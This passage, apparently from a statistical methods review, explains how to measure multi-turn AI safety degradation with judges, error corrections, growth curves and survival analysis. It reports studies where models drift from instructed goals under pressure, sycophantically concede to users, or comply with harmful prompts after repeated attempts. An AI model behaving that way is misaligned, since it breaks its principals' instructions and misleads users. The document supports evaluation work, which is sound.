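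Branching can also help locate the cause of a failure. If the chance of failure rises from 3% at turn 14 to 70% at turn 15, testers can go back to the end of turn 14 and have the simulator write 20 alternative user messages. If the model usually fails whichever message it gets, the earlier conversation had already made failure likely. If it fails only after the original message, that message triggered the failure. Laban and colleagues could not locate a turning point this way from their final scores.

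Picking a reply at random in step 4 keeps the conversation typical of what the model would do. Always picking a safe reply lets testers measure risk past the point where most conversations would have failed, but it gives risky conversations too much weight at later turns, because many of them would have failed earlier. To correct for this, the analyst has to weight each conversation by its chance of reaching that turn without failing.

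Twenty replies to one history give a precise estimate of how a model behaves in that situation, but testers still need many different histories to estimate how it behaves in general. For 100 conversations of 20 turns, sampling ten replies per turn instead of one raises the number of replies to generate and judge from 2,000 to 20,000, though for some questions about carry-over the extra replies reduce the number of conversations needed.

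### Yes-or-no scores and graded scores

The simplest score is binary and marks each reply as safe or unsafe. Binary scores give failure rates that are easy to understand, but they count a slightly careless answer and detailed instructions for violence as the same failure. They can also make a gradual change look sudden. If a score rises over four turns from 5.8 to 6.4, 6.9 and 7.1, and 7 or above counts as a failure, the binary scores show three safe replies followed by a failure.

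Ordinal scores rank replies but don't specify how far apart the ranks are. Owiredu-Ashley and colleagues score replies from 1 to 5 and count 4 and 5 as harmful compliance. Averaging such scores assumes that the step from 1 to 2 matters as much as the step from 3 to 4, which is hard to defend because only the second step changes a reply from not harmful to harmful.

Continuous scores, like the ratings from 1 to 100 in the Leuven study, suit many of psychology's models best. A language model can easily produce such scores, but they may not measure severity. In the study of harm logs, the judge scored from 0 to 10 how well each message matched a definition, and the researchers treated the score as a rough measure of confidence. They counted most kinds of message as present at a score of 7 or higher, but required at least 9 for messages about harm. A message scored 9 is a clearer match than one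 scored 7, but not necessarily more harmful. It makes sense to keep the original scores and apply thresholds afterwards, so that other analysts can check whether a result depends on the thresholds.

### How much of the conversation the judge reads

A judge needs the earlier turns to interpret a reply such as "yes, that should work" or to notice a request spread over several messages. In *Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots* (2025), a language model reads the full dialogue to look for signs of unhealthy attachment. But a judge that does this has far more to read at turn 20 than at turn 2, which may change its accuracy. It may also mark down an acceptable reply because the previous one was terrible, which would look like carry-over in the model under test.

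Moore and colleagues chose a middle course and showed their judge the three preceding messages. With a fixed window, the judge reads a similar number of messages at almost every turn, so a growing transcript can't directly affect its accuracy. However, it can miss a plan assembled over twenty messages. Showing the judge the full history takes more compute, because scoring 20 replies separately, each with everything before it, means reading 210 turns' worth of text (1 + 2 + … + 20) instead of 20.

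Testers could score a subset of conversations both ways. If the two sets of scores differ more in later turns, either the harm is spread over several messages or the full-history judge has become less reliable, and people can read those cases to find out which. A more direct check is to place the same clearly safe reply after short and long histories that don't affect its meaning. If the judge fails the reply more often after the long histories, its error rate rises with length. The judge shouldn't be shown its own earlier scores, because it may repeat them.

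### How judge errors distort a trend

Two numbers describe the errors of a judge that gives yes-or-no scores. Sensitivity is the share of unsafe replies that it flags, and specificity is the share of safe replies that it passes. Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.95, and 50 of 1,000 replies are unsafe. It flags 85% of the 50 unsafe replies, which is 42.5 on average, and wrongly flags 5% of the 950 safe ones, which is 47.5. The observed failure rate is 90 in 1,000, or 9.0%, although the true rate is 5%. In general:

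observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

If the true rate is only 1%, the same judge reports 0.85 × 1% + 0.05 × 99% = 5.8%. A fivefold rise in real failures, from 1% to 5%, therefore appears as a rise from 5.8% to 9.0%, so the trend is still visible but looks far less serious. At the 1% rate, about 85% of the flags are false.

False flags also accumulate over a conversation. If every reply is safe and the judge wrongly flags 5% of them independently, the chance of at least one false flag is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, in 20 turns and 92% in 50. Keeping this chance at 5% over 20 turns requires a false-positive rate (1 − specificity) of about 0.26% per reply. If the errors cluster in certain conversations, fewer conversations will receive a false flag, but those that do will receive several.

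These examples assume that the judge is equally accurate at every turn. If its accuracy changes, the measured failure rate can show a trend even when the model's behaviour stays the same. In the following invented example, the model's true failure rate stays at 3% and the judge's sensitivity stays at 0.85, but the judge's specificity falls as the transcript grows.

| | Turn 1 | Turn 10 | Turn 20 |
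|---|---|---|---|
| True failure rate | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Judge's specificity | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Observed failure rate | 4.5% | 8.4% | 12.3% |

The observed rate nearly triples although the model hasn't changed. More conversations would only make the false trend look more certain. Branching would do the same, because the same judge scores the extra replies.

A judge that gets worse over a conversation can also hide a real decline in safety. If the true failure rate doubles from 5% to 10% while the judge's sensitivity falls from 0.90 to 0.46 and its specificity stays at 0.98, the observed rate is 6.4% at both the start and the end. But when failures are rare, specificity affects the observed rate much more than sensitivity does. At a true rate of 3%, a one-point drop in specificity raises the observed rate by 0.97 points, while a one-point drop in sensitivity lowers it by only 0.03.

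### How well judges agree with people

Measured agreement between judges and human labels is often moderate. *Quantifying LLM Safety Degradation Under Repeated Attacks Using Survival Analysis* (Topol, 2026), which repeatedly sent the same harmful prompts to small models, first compared two possible judges with human labels on 749 harmful cases. The better judge, Llama 3.1 70B, agreed with the human label in 76.5% of cases, disagreed in 17.1% and was inconclusive in 6.4%. These figures don't separate false alarms from missed failures, so an analyst can't use them in the formula above.

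In the study of harm logs, the judge agreed with the human majority on 77.9% of 560 checked labels. Kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.566 between the judge and the human majority and 0.613 among the humans. These values come from different versions of kappa, so they aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that much of the disagreement comes from the difficulty of the task. If people can't agree on what counts as a failure, no correction will recover a true failure rate, and the definition needs more work.

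The overall agreement of 78% can't be read as a 22% error rate across all messages, because the researchers deliberately chose half of the checked labels from cases the judge had flagged. They also read every message flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts, and confirmed 69 of the 81 suicide flags and 82 of the 133 violence flags. The 51 mistaken violence flags came from a collection of hundreds of thousands of messages, so the false-positive rate for this label was far below 0.1%. A strict threshold can evidently keep false alarms very rare, but it probably also makes the judge miss more cases. Nobody read all the unflagged messages, so the number of missed cases is unknown.

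Rare events require this kind of strictness. OpenAI estimated that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, a judge with the sensitivity (0.85) and specificity (0.95) used above would flag about 5% of all messages, and only about one flag in 590 would be correct.

### Several judges, human checks and corrections

Combining judges helps if they make different mistakes. Owiredu-Ashley and colleagues had Claude, Gemini and GPT models score each reply and took the median. They counted an attack as successful only if the median was 4 or 5 and at least two judges rated the reply harmful. With three independent judges as accurate as the one above, a majority vote would reduce the false-positive rate from 5% to 0.7% and raise sensitivity from 85% to 94%. The chance of wrongly flagging at least one reply in a 20-turn conversation with no harmful replies would fall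 from 64% to about 14%.

Real judges are unlikely to be independent, because they are trained on similar data and may misread the same replies. The three judges in this study showed limited agreement, and all came from the same companies as the models under test. Asking one model repeatedly is cheaper but removes only its random errors. The parasocial-relationships study combined five evaluations of each dialogue and tried three thresholds for how many had to agree. If the evaluations' errors were independent, requiring all five to agree would almost eliminate false alarms, but it would also reduce a sensitivity of 85% per evaluation to 44% overall.

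To estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity, people need to read replies that it passed as well as replies that it flagged. When failures are rare, they must read many passed replies to find a few missed failures. With the judge above and a true failure rate of 5%, reading 500 passed replies would turn up about four. Testers can supplement these checks with replies that they already know to be unsafe, placed at different turns.

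Once testers know the two error rates, they can solve the formula for the true rate:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which epidemiologists devised for imperfect medical tests. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) both apply it to language-model judges, and the latter also shows how to divide the human-checked sample to make the result more precise. For the judge above, an observed 5.8% gives (0.058 − 0.05) / 0.80, which is the correct rate of 1%.

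When failures are rare, a small error in the estimated specificity changes the corrected rate a lot. If the specificity is really 0.96, the same 5.8% implies a true rate of 2.2%, and if it is 0.94, the corrected rate is negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used a judge to find similar comments in reviews of scientific papers, sets negative rates to zero. Its specificity estimate of 0.968 comes from 91 correct decisions out of 94, so the true value could plausibly be from about 0.91 to 0.99. That range is narrow enough for common events but too wide for a failure rate of 1%. To estimate the uncertainty in its corrected rates, the study repeatedly resampled both the error rates and whole papers, because comments on the same paper are related. In a conversation test, analysts should resample whole conversations or scenarios for the same reason.

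Reusing one set of error rates for all turns is also risky. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, demonstrates the equivalent mistake in comparisons between models. The correction divides by Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags safe and unsafe replies equally often. On biology questions, one judge had a J of 0.18 for one model's answers and 0.53 for another's. When Fiedler applied one model's error rates to both, the corrected comparison could favour the wrong model with high confidence.

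The same reversal can happen between early and late turns. Suppose true failures fall from 6% to 4% while the judge's specificity falls from 0.97 to 0.93 and its sensitivity stays at 0.85. The observed failure rate rises from 7.9% to 10.1%. Correcting both rates with the early error rates gives 6% and 8.7%, so safety appears to worsen even though it improved. To avoid this, testers should have people check samples from early, middle and late turns, then correct each group using its own error rates.

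Fiedler found that another method, PPI++, holds up better when the judge is poor. It begins with the failure rate that people found in the checked sample and uses the judge only to adjust it:

estimate = human rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate for all replies − judge's rate in the sample)

The weight λ is chosen to make the estimate as precise as possible, and is close to zero if the judge's scores have little to do with the human ones. For example, people might find failures in 4% of 400 late replies, while the judge flags 10% of those 400 and 11% of all late replies. With λ at 0.5, the estimate is 4% + 0.5 × (11% − 10%) = 4.5%. The human rate alone would have a standard error of about one percentage point, so checking 400 replies at each stage of the conversation could reveal a rise from 1% to 5%, but could not reliably reveal a rise from 1% to 2%.

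## Multilevel growth curves for gradual trends

Once every reply has a score, testers can plot the average score at each turn and see whether it falls. A multilevel growth curve model estimates this average trend and how much the trend varies between conversations. It is called "multilevel" because the turns are grouped within conversations.

### A line for each conversation

The model starts with a straight line for each conversation:

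yᵢₜ = aᵢ + bᵢ × (t − 1) + eᵢₜ

Here yᵢₜ is the safety score of conversation i at turn t. The intercept aᵢ is the height of the line at turn 1, and the slope bᵢ is the change per turn. The residual eᵢₜ is the difference between the actual score and the line, and its standard deviation is σ.

The second step treats the intercepts and slopes as draws from a population of possible conversations:

aᵢ = β₀ + uᵢ
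bᵢ = β₁ + vᵢ

The average conversation starts at β₀ and changes by β₁ per turn. Conversation i differs from the average starting point by uᵢ and from the average change per turn by vᵢ. Analysts usually assume that uᵢ and vᵢ are normally distributed with standard deviations τ₀ and τ₁, and they also estimate the correlation between the two. A slope that can vary between conversations is called a random slope, and τ₁² is the slope variance.

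Suppose safety scores run from 0 to 100, and the average conversation starts at 80 and loses one point per turn, reaching 61 at turn 20. If τ₁, the standard deviation of the slopes across conversations, is 0.2, about 95% of conversations lose between 0.6 and 1.4 points per turn, so practically all of them get worse. If τ₁ is 1, the average decline is the same, but about 16% of conversations improve and another 16% lose more than two points per turn, or over 38 points by turn 20. In the first case, a developer should look for a cause that affects every conversation, such as length. In the second, it makes more sense to look for what the worst conversations have in common.

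The correlation between intercepts and slopes matters too, because a flat slope can mean that a model failed from the start. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) had a judge score all five turns of 289 conversations in which users pressed models to agree with them. Models drifted towards the user's view in 51.0% of conversations when the user probed for an opinion directly and in 36.3% when the probing was indirect. Yet indirect probing produced more agreement overall, because the models conceded at turn 1 and had little room left to drift.

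A simpler approach is to fit a separate line to each conversation and average the slopes. Singh, Keavney and colleagues (2026), in *CoMPASS*, did this in a test of whether chatbots encourage simulated users to become emotionally attached to them. The conversations ran for up to 12 turns, and every conversation with at least four scored turns got its own slope. But a slope fitted to a few turns is very imprecise. For a conversation of T turns, its standard error is:

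σ / √(T(T² − 1) / 12)

This is more than five times as large for four turns as for 12, though both slopes count equally in the average. With σ at 10 points, estimated slopes from five-turn conversations would have a standard deviation of 3.2 points per turn even if the true slopes were identical. The multilevel model separates this noise from real differences between conversations. It also pulls each conversation's estimated slope towards the average, more strongly the fewer turns the conversation has.

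### Pass/fail scores

A straight line doesn't suit pass/fail scores, because it can predict a failure rate below 0% or above 100%. Analysts instead model the log odds of failure. If p is the chance of failure, the odds are p / (1 − p), and the log odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. The logistic version of the model is:

log odds of pᵢₜ = aᵢ + bᵢ × (t − 1)

A positive slope now means that failures become more likely. The model has no residual term, because the randomness lies in whether a reply with, say, a 10% risk actually fails. If a conversation starts at log-odds of −4 and its slope is 0.2, its chance of failure rises from 1.8% at turn 1 to 45% at turn 20, and each turn multiplies the odds by about 1.22. For graded scores, Aquilina and colleagues used an ordinal version, which models the odds of scoring at or above each grade and so doesn't assume that the grades are evenly spaced.

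The slope within a conversation is steeper than the slope of the average curve, because the risk of failure climbs steeply at a different time in each conversation and averaging spreads the climb over more turns. For example, two kinds of conversation might be equally common, with the log odds of failure rising over ten turns from −3 to −1 in the low-risk kind and from 1 to 3 in the high-risk kind. The chance of failure would then rise from 5% to 27% in the low-risk kind and from 73% to 95% in the high-risk kind, and the average would rise from 39% to 61%. The odds of failure would multiply by 7.4 within each kind, but the odds calculated from the average would multiply by only 2.5.

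If conversations differ only in their intercepts, with variance τ₀², the average slope on the log-odds scale is roughly the conversation-specific slope divided by √(1 + 0.35τ₀²). *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), a study of sycophancy in models that handle both images and text, gives a realistic value for this kind of variance, 2.85 between test questions on the log-odds scale. If conversations differed as much, each conversation's slope would be about 1.4 times as steep as the average one.

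Both slopes are correct. The conversation-specific slope shows how quickly risk grows for one user as the conversation continues, while the average curve shows how many unsafe replies to expect at each turn across all users. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025) explicitly chose to estimate the average, using a model that included the number of turns so far (one to seven).

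To get the average from a multilevel model, the analyst has to average the predicted chances of failure over the whole distribution of conversations. Setting uᵢ and vᵢ to zero gives only the chance for the typical conversation. With a typical starting value of −4 and a variance of 2.85, the typical conversation has a 1.8% chance of failure at turn 1, but the average over all conversations is 5.2%.

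Rare failures can also prevent the software from reaching a stable estimate. Newsom (2019), in *Sample Size Issues and Power*, warns that this is especially likely when there are few groups and each has few observations.

### Centring predictors on the conversation's mean

Growth curves can include other predictors that change from turn to turn, such as the user's distress. Such a predictor mixes two comparisons, one between more and less distressed moments in the same conversation and one between conversations with more and less distressed users. The two can give opposite results, as with the fast and slow typists.

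Suppose a chatbot's safety score falls by three points for each extra point of distress within a conversation. But the chatbot is more cautious from the start with very distressed users, so a conversation's average score is two points higher for each extra point of average distress. If half of the variation in distress lies between conversations, an ordinary regression gives a slope of (−3 + 2) / 2 = −0.5, which describes neither relationship.

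The solution is to split the predictor into the conversation's mean and the turn's distance from that mean:

score = intercept + W × (distress at this turn − conversation's mean distress) + B × (conversation's mean distress)

W is the within-conversation effect, here −3, and B is the between-conversation effect, here +2.

Turn number can cause the same confusion. If every conversation has 20 turns, they all have the same mean turn number, so the slope describes only change within conversations. If lengths differ, the slope may also reflect differences between short and long conversations. In a straight-line model, adding each conversation's length as a separate predictor fixes this problem and keeps the intercept at turn 1.

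*Useless but Safe?* (2026) illustrates the between-conversation comparison. It gave each conversation a single safety score and found that the score was 0.082 higher for each additional turn, after adjusting for safety at turn 1 and the number of benign turns. Longer conversations were therefore safer overall, but this doesn't show that conversations became safer as they went on.

Centring doesn't establish cause and effect, because an earlier bad reply may have caused the distress. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) proposes choosing the next message at random at a given turn, which makes the message depend less on the history. With a user simulator, testers could write calm and distressed versions of the same message and pick one at random.

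### The four invented sets

Straight lines fitted to the four sets of conversations with the same 10% failure rate give the following results. The slopes are in percentage points per turn, and the figures ignore chance variation.

| Set | Mean slope | Standard deviation of slopes | Standard deviation of conversations' average failure rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All-or-nothing | 0 | 0 | 30 points |
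| Late | 2.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Switching | 1.5 | 3.0 | 20 points |

The model distinguishes all four sets. Its estimates also correctly show that risk doesn't change in the first two sets, that every late conversation follows the same course, and that the switching conversations differ in their trends.

However, the line badly misrepresents the shape of the late and switching sets. For the late set, it predicts failure rates of −16% at turn 1, 30% at turn 18 and 36% at turn 20, while the true rates are 0%, 0% and 100%. A developer relying on the line would expect a moderate risk from the middle of the conversation onwards and miss the sudden failure at turn 19.

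In the switching set, the line for a conversation that fails gives a risk of 46% at turn 10 and 54% at turn 11, but the actual risk jumped from 0% to 100%. The normal distribution of slopes, with a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 3.0, also implies that 31% of conversations became safer, though none did.

A logistic curve can't go below zero but doesn't solve the problem. In the late set, a steeper curve always fits better, so the estimated slope grows without limit. In the all-or-nothing set, the estimated intercept variance also grows without limit. An analyst who gets an enormous estimate or a failed fit should look at the individual trajectories before repairing the model.

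### Curves, plateaus and bends

Real trends often don't follow a straight line. *TAF-MED* (2026), a three-turn test in which users say they intend to treat themselves, counts recoveries from unsafe to safe replies as well as failures. Suppose that 20% of replies are unsafe at turn 1, 65% at turn 2 and, after some recoveries, 55% at turn 3. A straight line fitted to these invented rates would rise by 17.5 points per turn and predict 82% at turn 4, even though the rate fell between turns 2 and 3.

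*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports a dip and recovery in crisis detection. In a scenario where a 17-year-old discloses self-harm, GPT-4o's detection score averaged 6.76 over the whole conversation but fell to 3.6 in the early disclosure turns. Scores across the tested models routinely returned to between 9 and 10 by turns 8–10. A line fitted to such a trajectory could slope upwards and suggest improvement, hiding the more important failure at the moment of disclosure.

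Adding a term in (t − 1)² lets a trend bend once, and higher powers allow more bends. Extra terms never worsen the fit to the data they are fitted to, so analysts need a check against overfitting. *Beyond Small Talk* (2026) tried polynomials of degree one to four, tested each on conversations left out of the fit, and chose the simplest whose error was within one standard error of the best. Because its conversations differed in length, it rescaled the turn numbers in each to run from 0 to 1. Turn 6 of 11 and turn 21 of 41 both become 0.5, so this scale suits questions about the middle or end of a conversation but not about what happens after 20 turns.

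A levelling-off curve has a floor that the score approaches:

score at turn t = floor + (start − floor) × e^(−k(t − 1))

The rate k determines how quickly the curve falls towards its floor. With a start of 90, a floor of 60 and k at 0.3, half of the fall happens within 2.3 turns and 95% within ten. A straight line fitted to the first few turns would wrongly predict a fall far below 60. *Drift No More?* (2025) reports drift that levels off in this way.

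A piecewise model joins two straight lines at a chosen turn, called a knot. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) found that this fitted better than straight, quadratic and logarithmic curves. They had language models play students with ADHD in 1,200 conversations of 28 messages, 14 from each side. After every four messages, four models rated how strongly the student's symptoms showed, on a scale from 0 to 54. In the 200 conversations without reminders, the average fell from 27.5 to 7.6. It fell by about 2.4 points per rating after the second, which implies a drop of roughly 8 points between the first two ratings. A single straight line would have made the early drop look too small and the later decline too steep.

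Leins and colleagues placed the knot at the second rating because their reminders could not take effect until after it. If testers don't know in advance where the trend bends, they also have to estimate the knot's position, which turns the problem into change-point detection.

### Growth mixture models and false groups

The switching set contains two groups, and a growth mixture model could find them. The model assumes the conversations come from several hidden classes, each with its own average intercept and slope. It estimates the size of each class and the probability that each conversation belongs to it. The analyst fits models with one, two, three or more classes and compares them, usually with a measure that rewards fit and penalises complexity.

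A better fit with several classes doesn't prove that the classes exist. The usual model assumes normal distributions within each class, but real slopes may be skewed. Safety may decline slightly in most conversations and steeply in a few, with every degree in between. Two or three normal distributions together can fit that shape better than one can, so the fitted model has a large "stable" class and a small "declining" class. Safety scores are especially prone to this problem because many of them sit at the top of the scale. More data makes it worse, because the departure from a normal distribution becomes easier to detect.

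*Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (2025) fitted such a model to the symptoms of people who tried a therapy-style chatbot. It chose three classes over four because one class in the four-class solution contained less than 5% of the sample and the trajectories crossed in a way that suggested overfitting. This was a sensible precaution, but even three classes may be too many if the underlying differences are continuous.

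*How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) sorted 15 AI models into four "trajectory regimes" by how they responded to a scripted 30-day conversation. The regimes may be a useful description, but 15 trajectories are too few to show that the models fall into four distinct types rather than varying continuously in how soon they recognise the delusion.

Testers can check the classes by rerunning the scenarios. If conversations from the same scenario are consistently assigned to the same class, the class at least reflects something stable about the scenario. Testers can also simulate data from a single population with skewed slopes and see how often the software reports two or more classes. If it usually does, they shouldn't treat the classes in their real data as separate populations.

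### Conversations that end early

Differences in conversation length can create a false trend, as in the logs of real users, but they can also hide a real one when conversations end for reasons linked to the model's behaviour. Suppose 50 conversations have a constant 10% failure rate. In another 50, the rate starts at 10% and rises by ten points per turn until turn 6, after which the users leave because they have everything they wanted. The average failure rate falls from 35% at turn 6 to 10% at turn 7, although no conversation became safer.

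The test by Singh and colleagues shows how strong this selection can be. The simulated user could end a conversation early if the chatbot repeatedly refused to go along with the attachment or accepted it so completely that no further escalation was possible. Under pressure, 71 of 80 conversations with Claude Haiku 4.5 ended early in refusal, and 74 of 80 with Gemini 3 Flash ended early in acceptance. The control conversations had no such stopping rule, so almost all ran for the full 12 turns. Comparing late turns therefore means comparing nearly all the control conversations with the few, unusual pressured conversations that were still running.

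A growth model can sometimes correct for this. If the decision to stop depends only on scores already recorded, a model with the right shape and random effects, fitted by maximum likelihood, still recovers the trend. It uses each conversation's early scores to estimate that conversation's trend, so in the invented example it would find a rising trend in half the conversations. But it can fail if the decision depends on something the scores leave out. A user simulator reads the full text of each reply, which may contain signs of encouragement or impatience that a score from 0 to 3 misses.

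Singh and colleagues checked their main results by filling in the missing turns. One method used zeros after a refusal and the conversation's highest score after an acceptance, and another repeated the last score. Under every method, the same six of eight models encouraged attachment significantly more under combined pressure than in the control conversations. The ratio between the highest- and lowest-scoring models grew from 7.1 to more than nine. These checks support comparisons of averages but are less helpful for slopes, because repeating the last score adds a flat stretch that can hide a trend.

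Analysts can also model when conversations end together with the scores, as *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* did for people who missed assessments. The result then depends on assumptions about the unobserved scores. With simulated users, it's better to run every conversation to the same length and record the turn at which the user would have left. The turns after that point may be less realistic, but testers can analyse the data with and without them.

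### Evidence on trends in language models

No safety study published by early December 2026 appears to fit random slopes over turns, though several come close. Aquilina and colleagues used random intercepts for personas and conversations. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) estimated an effect of turn, but its only random effects were intercepts for topics and scenarios. Singh and colleagues' main model attributed 18% of the random variation to differences between individual conversations, but didn't estimate how their trends differed.

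Leaving out random slopes can make an average trend look far more certain than it is. In the earlier example with a slope standard deviation of 1, with 100 conversations of 20 turns and σ = 10, the true standard error of the mean slope is about 0.11 points per turn, but a model with only random intercepts would give about 0.045. An estimated decline of 0.15 points per turn would look highly significant even though it could easily be due to chance.

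Leins and colleagues included a random slope for each conversation, but they measured how well a model stays in character, not safety. Some of their fits were also singular, which typically means that the software estimated a variance as zero or a correlation as exactly 1 or −1. The average slopes barely changed when they simplified the model, but they caution that this doesn't validate every estimate of the variation between conversations. *It's My Turn! Interpretable Methods Reveal Developmental Differences from Mother-Child Conversational Dynamics* (2026) modelled a categorical outcome, the type of transition between speakers, with an intercept and slope for each mother–child pair, without apparent technical problems. So the method is feasible for conversations, and safety researchers could use it on scores they already have.

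Evidence on average trends is mixed. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) had four models from 2024 manage a simulated share portfolio. The instructions set a goal, such as minimising carbon emissions, while emails and news articles pushed towards a competing goal, such as profit. The drift score compared the share of its budget that the agent invested in line with its goal to the share in a run without pressure. When the instructions stated the goal briefly, scores after 30 simulated quarters ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 for the low-emissions goal and from 0.51 to 0.93 for the profit goal, on a scale from 0 to 1. Telling the agents more forcefully to ignore other goals greatly reduced drift.

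Each point on the published curves over time includes all the quarters before it, so these aren't growth curves in the sense used here. If an agent with a constant budget invested correctly for 15 quarters and wrongly for the next 15, the running share of its budget that was misdirected would rise gradually from 0 to 0.5, even though the change was abrupt. Arike and colleagues also set negative scores to zero, so random differences between runs can only increase the average. An analyst looking for a trend should use each quarter's investments separately.

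A second experiment gives better evidence that longer histories matter. The agents first pursued a temporary goal for between 2 and 64 steps, then had to return to the original one. Drift generally increased with the length of the temporary phase. The main exception was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which never bought the wrong shares in 240 runs, though in the hardest setting it often failed to sell the ones it already had.

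To find out why, the researchers replaced the temporary phase with meaningless text of the same length, and drift was mostly much lower. When they replaced the agent's own past actions with random strings, drift rose with the number of these examples. They consider this only suggestive evidence that agents copy the pattern of their earlier behaviour, because most of the correlations weren't statistically significant. If they are right, a growth model should include the number of earlier off-goal actions as well as the turn number.

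Logs of ordinary conversations show less of a pattern. In *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, Blevins (2026) studied conversations in eight languages from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with older versions of ChatGPT. She measured style rather than safety, specifically whether each side was more likely than usual to use a type of word just after the other had used it. Ten of the 32 slopes over turns were significant at the 5% level, and five at the 1% level. Chance alone would produce about 1.6 and 0.3, so some of the trends are probably real, but they had no consistent direction. For example, both sides matched each other's function words (such as pronouns and articles) more over time in Russian and less in Portuguese.

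The conversations had at most ten turns and averaged between 3.5 and 6, depending on the language. Blevins dropped turns with fewer than 100 utterances, such as turns 9 and 10 in Turkish. This removes the noisiest points, but the remaining late turns still come only from conversations long enough to reach them. Her slopes also describe rates pooled across conversations, so steep trends in opposite directions could cancel out.

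Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, found that safety improved slightly as conversations went on. They had models play pairs such as a school principal and a teacher, with one asking the other for something unsafe. When the higher-ranking character asked, GPT-5 complied in 7.6% of cases at turn 5, 7.3% at turn 10 and 7.1% at turn 15, while Llama 3.1 8B went from 9.0% to 8.5%. Attempts at persuasion also became slightly less successful. These changes are tiny compared with the judge's error, since human annotators disagreed with about one in five of its verdicts. Measurements at three turns are also too few to tell a steady decline from an early drop that levels off.

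Trends may depend more on a conversation's subject than on its length alone. In *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*, response quality often fell faster over five questions about family, self-harm, sexual content, health or online safety than over harmless questions, where it was usually stable or improved. The pattern also differed between models. A random slope for each scenario would estimate how much trends vary between scenarios, after allowing for the imprecision of slopes fitted to only five turns.

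## Time to the first failure

A growth curve describes how the failure rate changes over the turns, but the straight line fitted to the late set missed the jump at turn 19. When a single unsafe reply can cause all the harm, testers may also care more about how long a conversation stays safe than about the trend, and survival analysis estimates that time directly.

### Hazard, survival and censoring

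To estimate the hazard at a turn, an analyst divides the number of first failures at that turn by the number of conversations at risk, meaning those that reached the turn without a failure. The survival curve gives the probability that a conversation has had no failure up to and including turn t. It is the product of the chances of passing each turn safely:

S(t) = (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − hₜ)

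The table works this out for 20 invented conversations of up to five turns, some of which the simulated user ended early.

| Turn | At risk | First failures | Ended without failure | Hazard | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 2 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 18 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 15 | 3 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 10 | 1 | 4 | 0.10 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 0.20 | 0.52 |

The 13 conversations that ended without a failure are censored, meaning that each counts as at risk up to its last turn and then drops out of the calculation. The Kaplan–Meier estimator, which uses this method, gives a 48% chance of a failure by turn 5. Dividing the seven failures by all 20 conversations gives 35%, which is too low because it treats the nine conversations that ended without a failure before turn 5 as if they would have stayed safe. Leaving those nine out gives seven of 11, or 64%, which is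 too high because it discards their safe turns and keeps every failure.

The estimator assumes that conversations that ended early would, if continued, have had the same risk of failure as those that did continue. The test by Singh and colleagues would violate this assumption, because its simulated users left after repeated refusals or complete acceptance. False alarms from the judge also distort this estimate more than they would an average, because a single false alarm ends a conversation's record.

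When fewer than half of the conversations fail, the median survival time is unknown. Researchers sometimes report the median among the failures instead, which can be very misleading. Topol gives a median of two tries before Llama 3.2 complied with a harmful prompt, but 90% of the prompts still had not succeeded after ten tries, so the median can only describe the six that did. A better summary is the restricted mean, the average number of safe turns before the first failure within a fixed limit. It equals the sum of the survival column, here about 3.7 out of five turns.

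### Estimating the hazard with logistic regression

An ordinary logistic regression can produce the same hazards. The analyst makes one row for each turn at which a conversation was at risk, and marks it 1 if the first failure came at that turn and 0 otherwise. A conversation that first failed at turn 3 becomes three rows (0, 0, 1), and one that ended safely after turn 2 becomes two (0, 0). *SurvICL* (2026), a paper on machine learning for survival data, describes this expansion as a way to turn survival analysis into classification.

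The 20 conversations become 68 rows. A regression with a separate intercept for each turn reproduces the hazards in the table. At turn 3, for example, the intercept is ln(0.2 / 0.8) = −1.39. Turn 2 has no failures, so its intercept would fall without limit. With data this sparse, it is better to fit a line or a smooth curve over the turns.

The regression can treat rows from the same conversation as separate observations because multiplying their probabilities gives the correct probability for the conversation. For example, the probability that the first failure comes at turn 3 is (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)h₃, which is the product of the probabilities of the three rows. Conversations from the same scenario share its difficulty, however, so the model needs a random intercept for each scenario.

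*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) fitted a regression of this kind to 84,540 runs of up to 20 steps. The experiment adapted the marshmallow test, in which children can eat one treat now or wait for two. At each step, a language model chose to wait or to take the smaller reward. Taking the smaller reward ended the run and counted as the failure. The experiment covered eight models and 64 combinations of conditions, such as whether the model played a child or an adult and whether it could see what other agents did.

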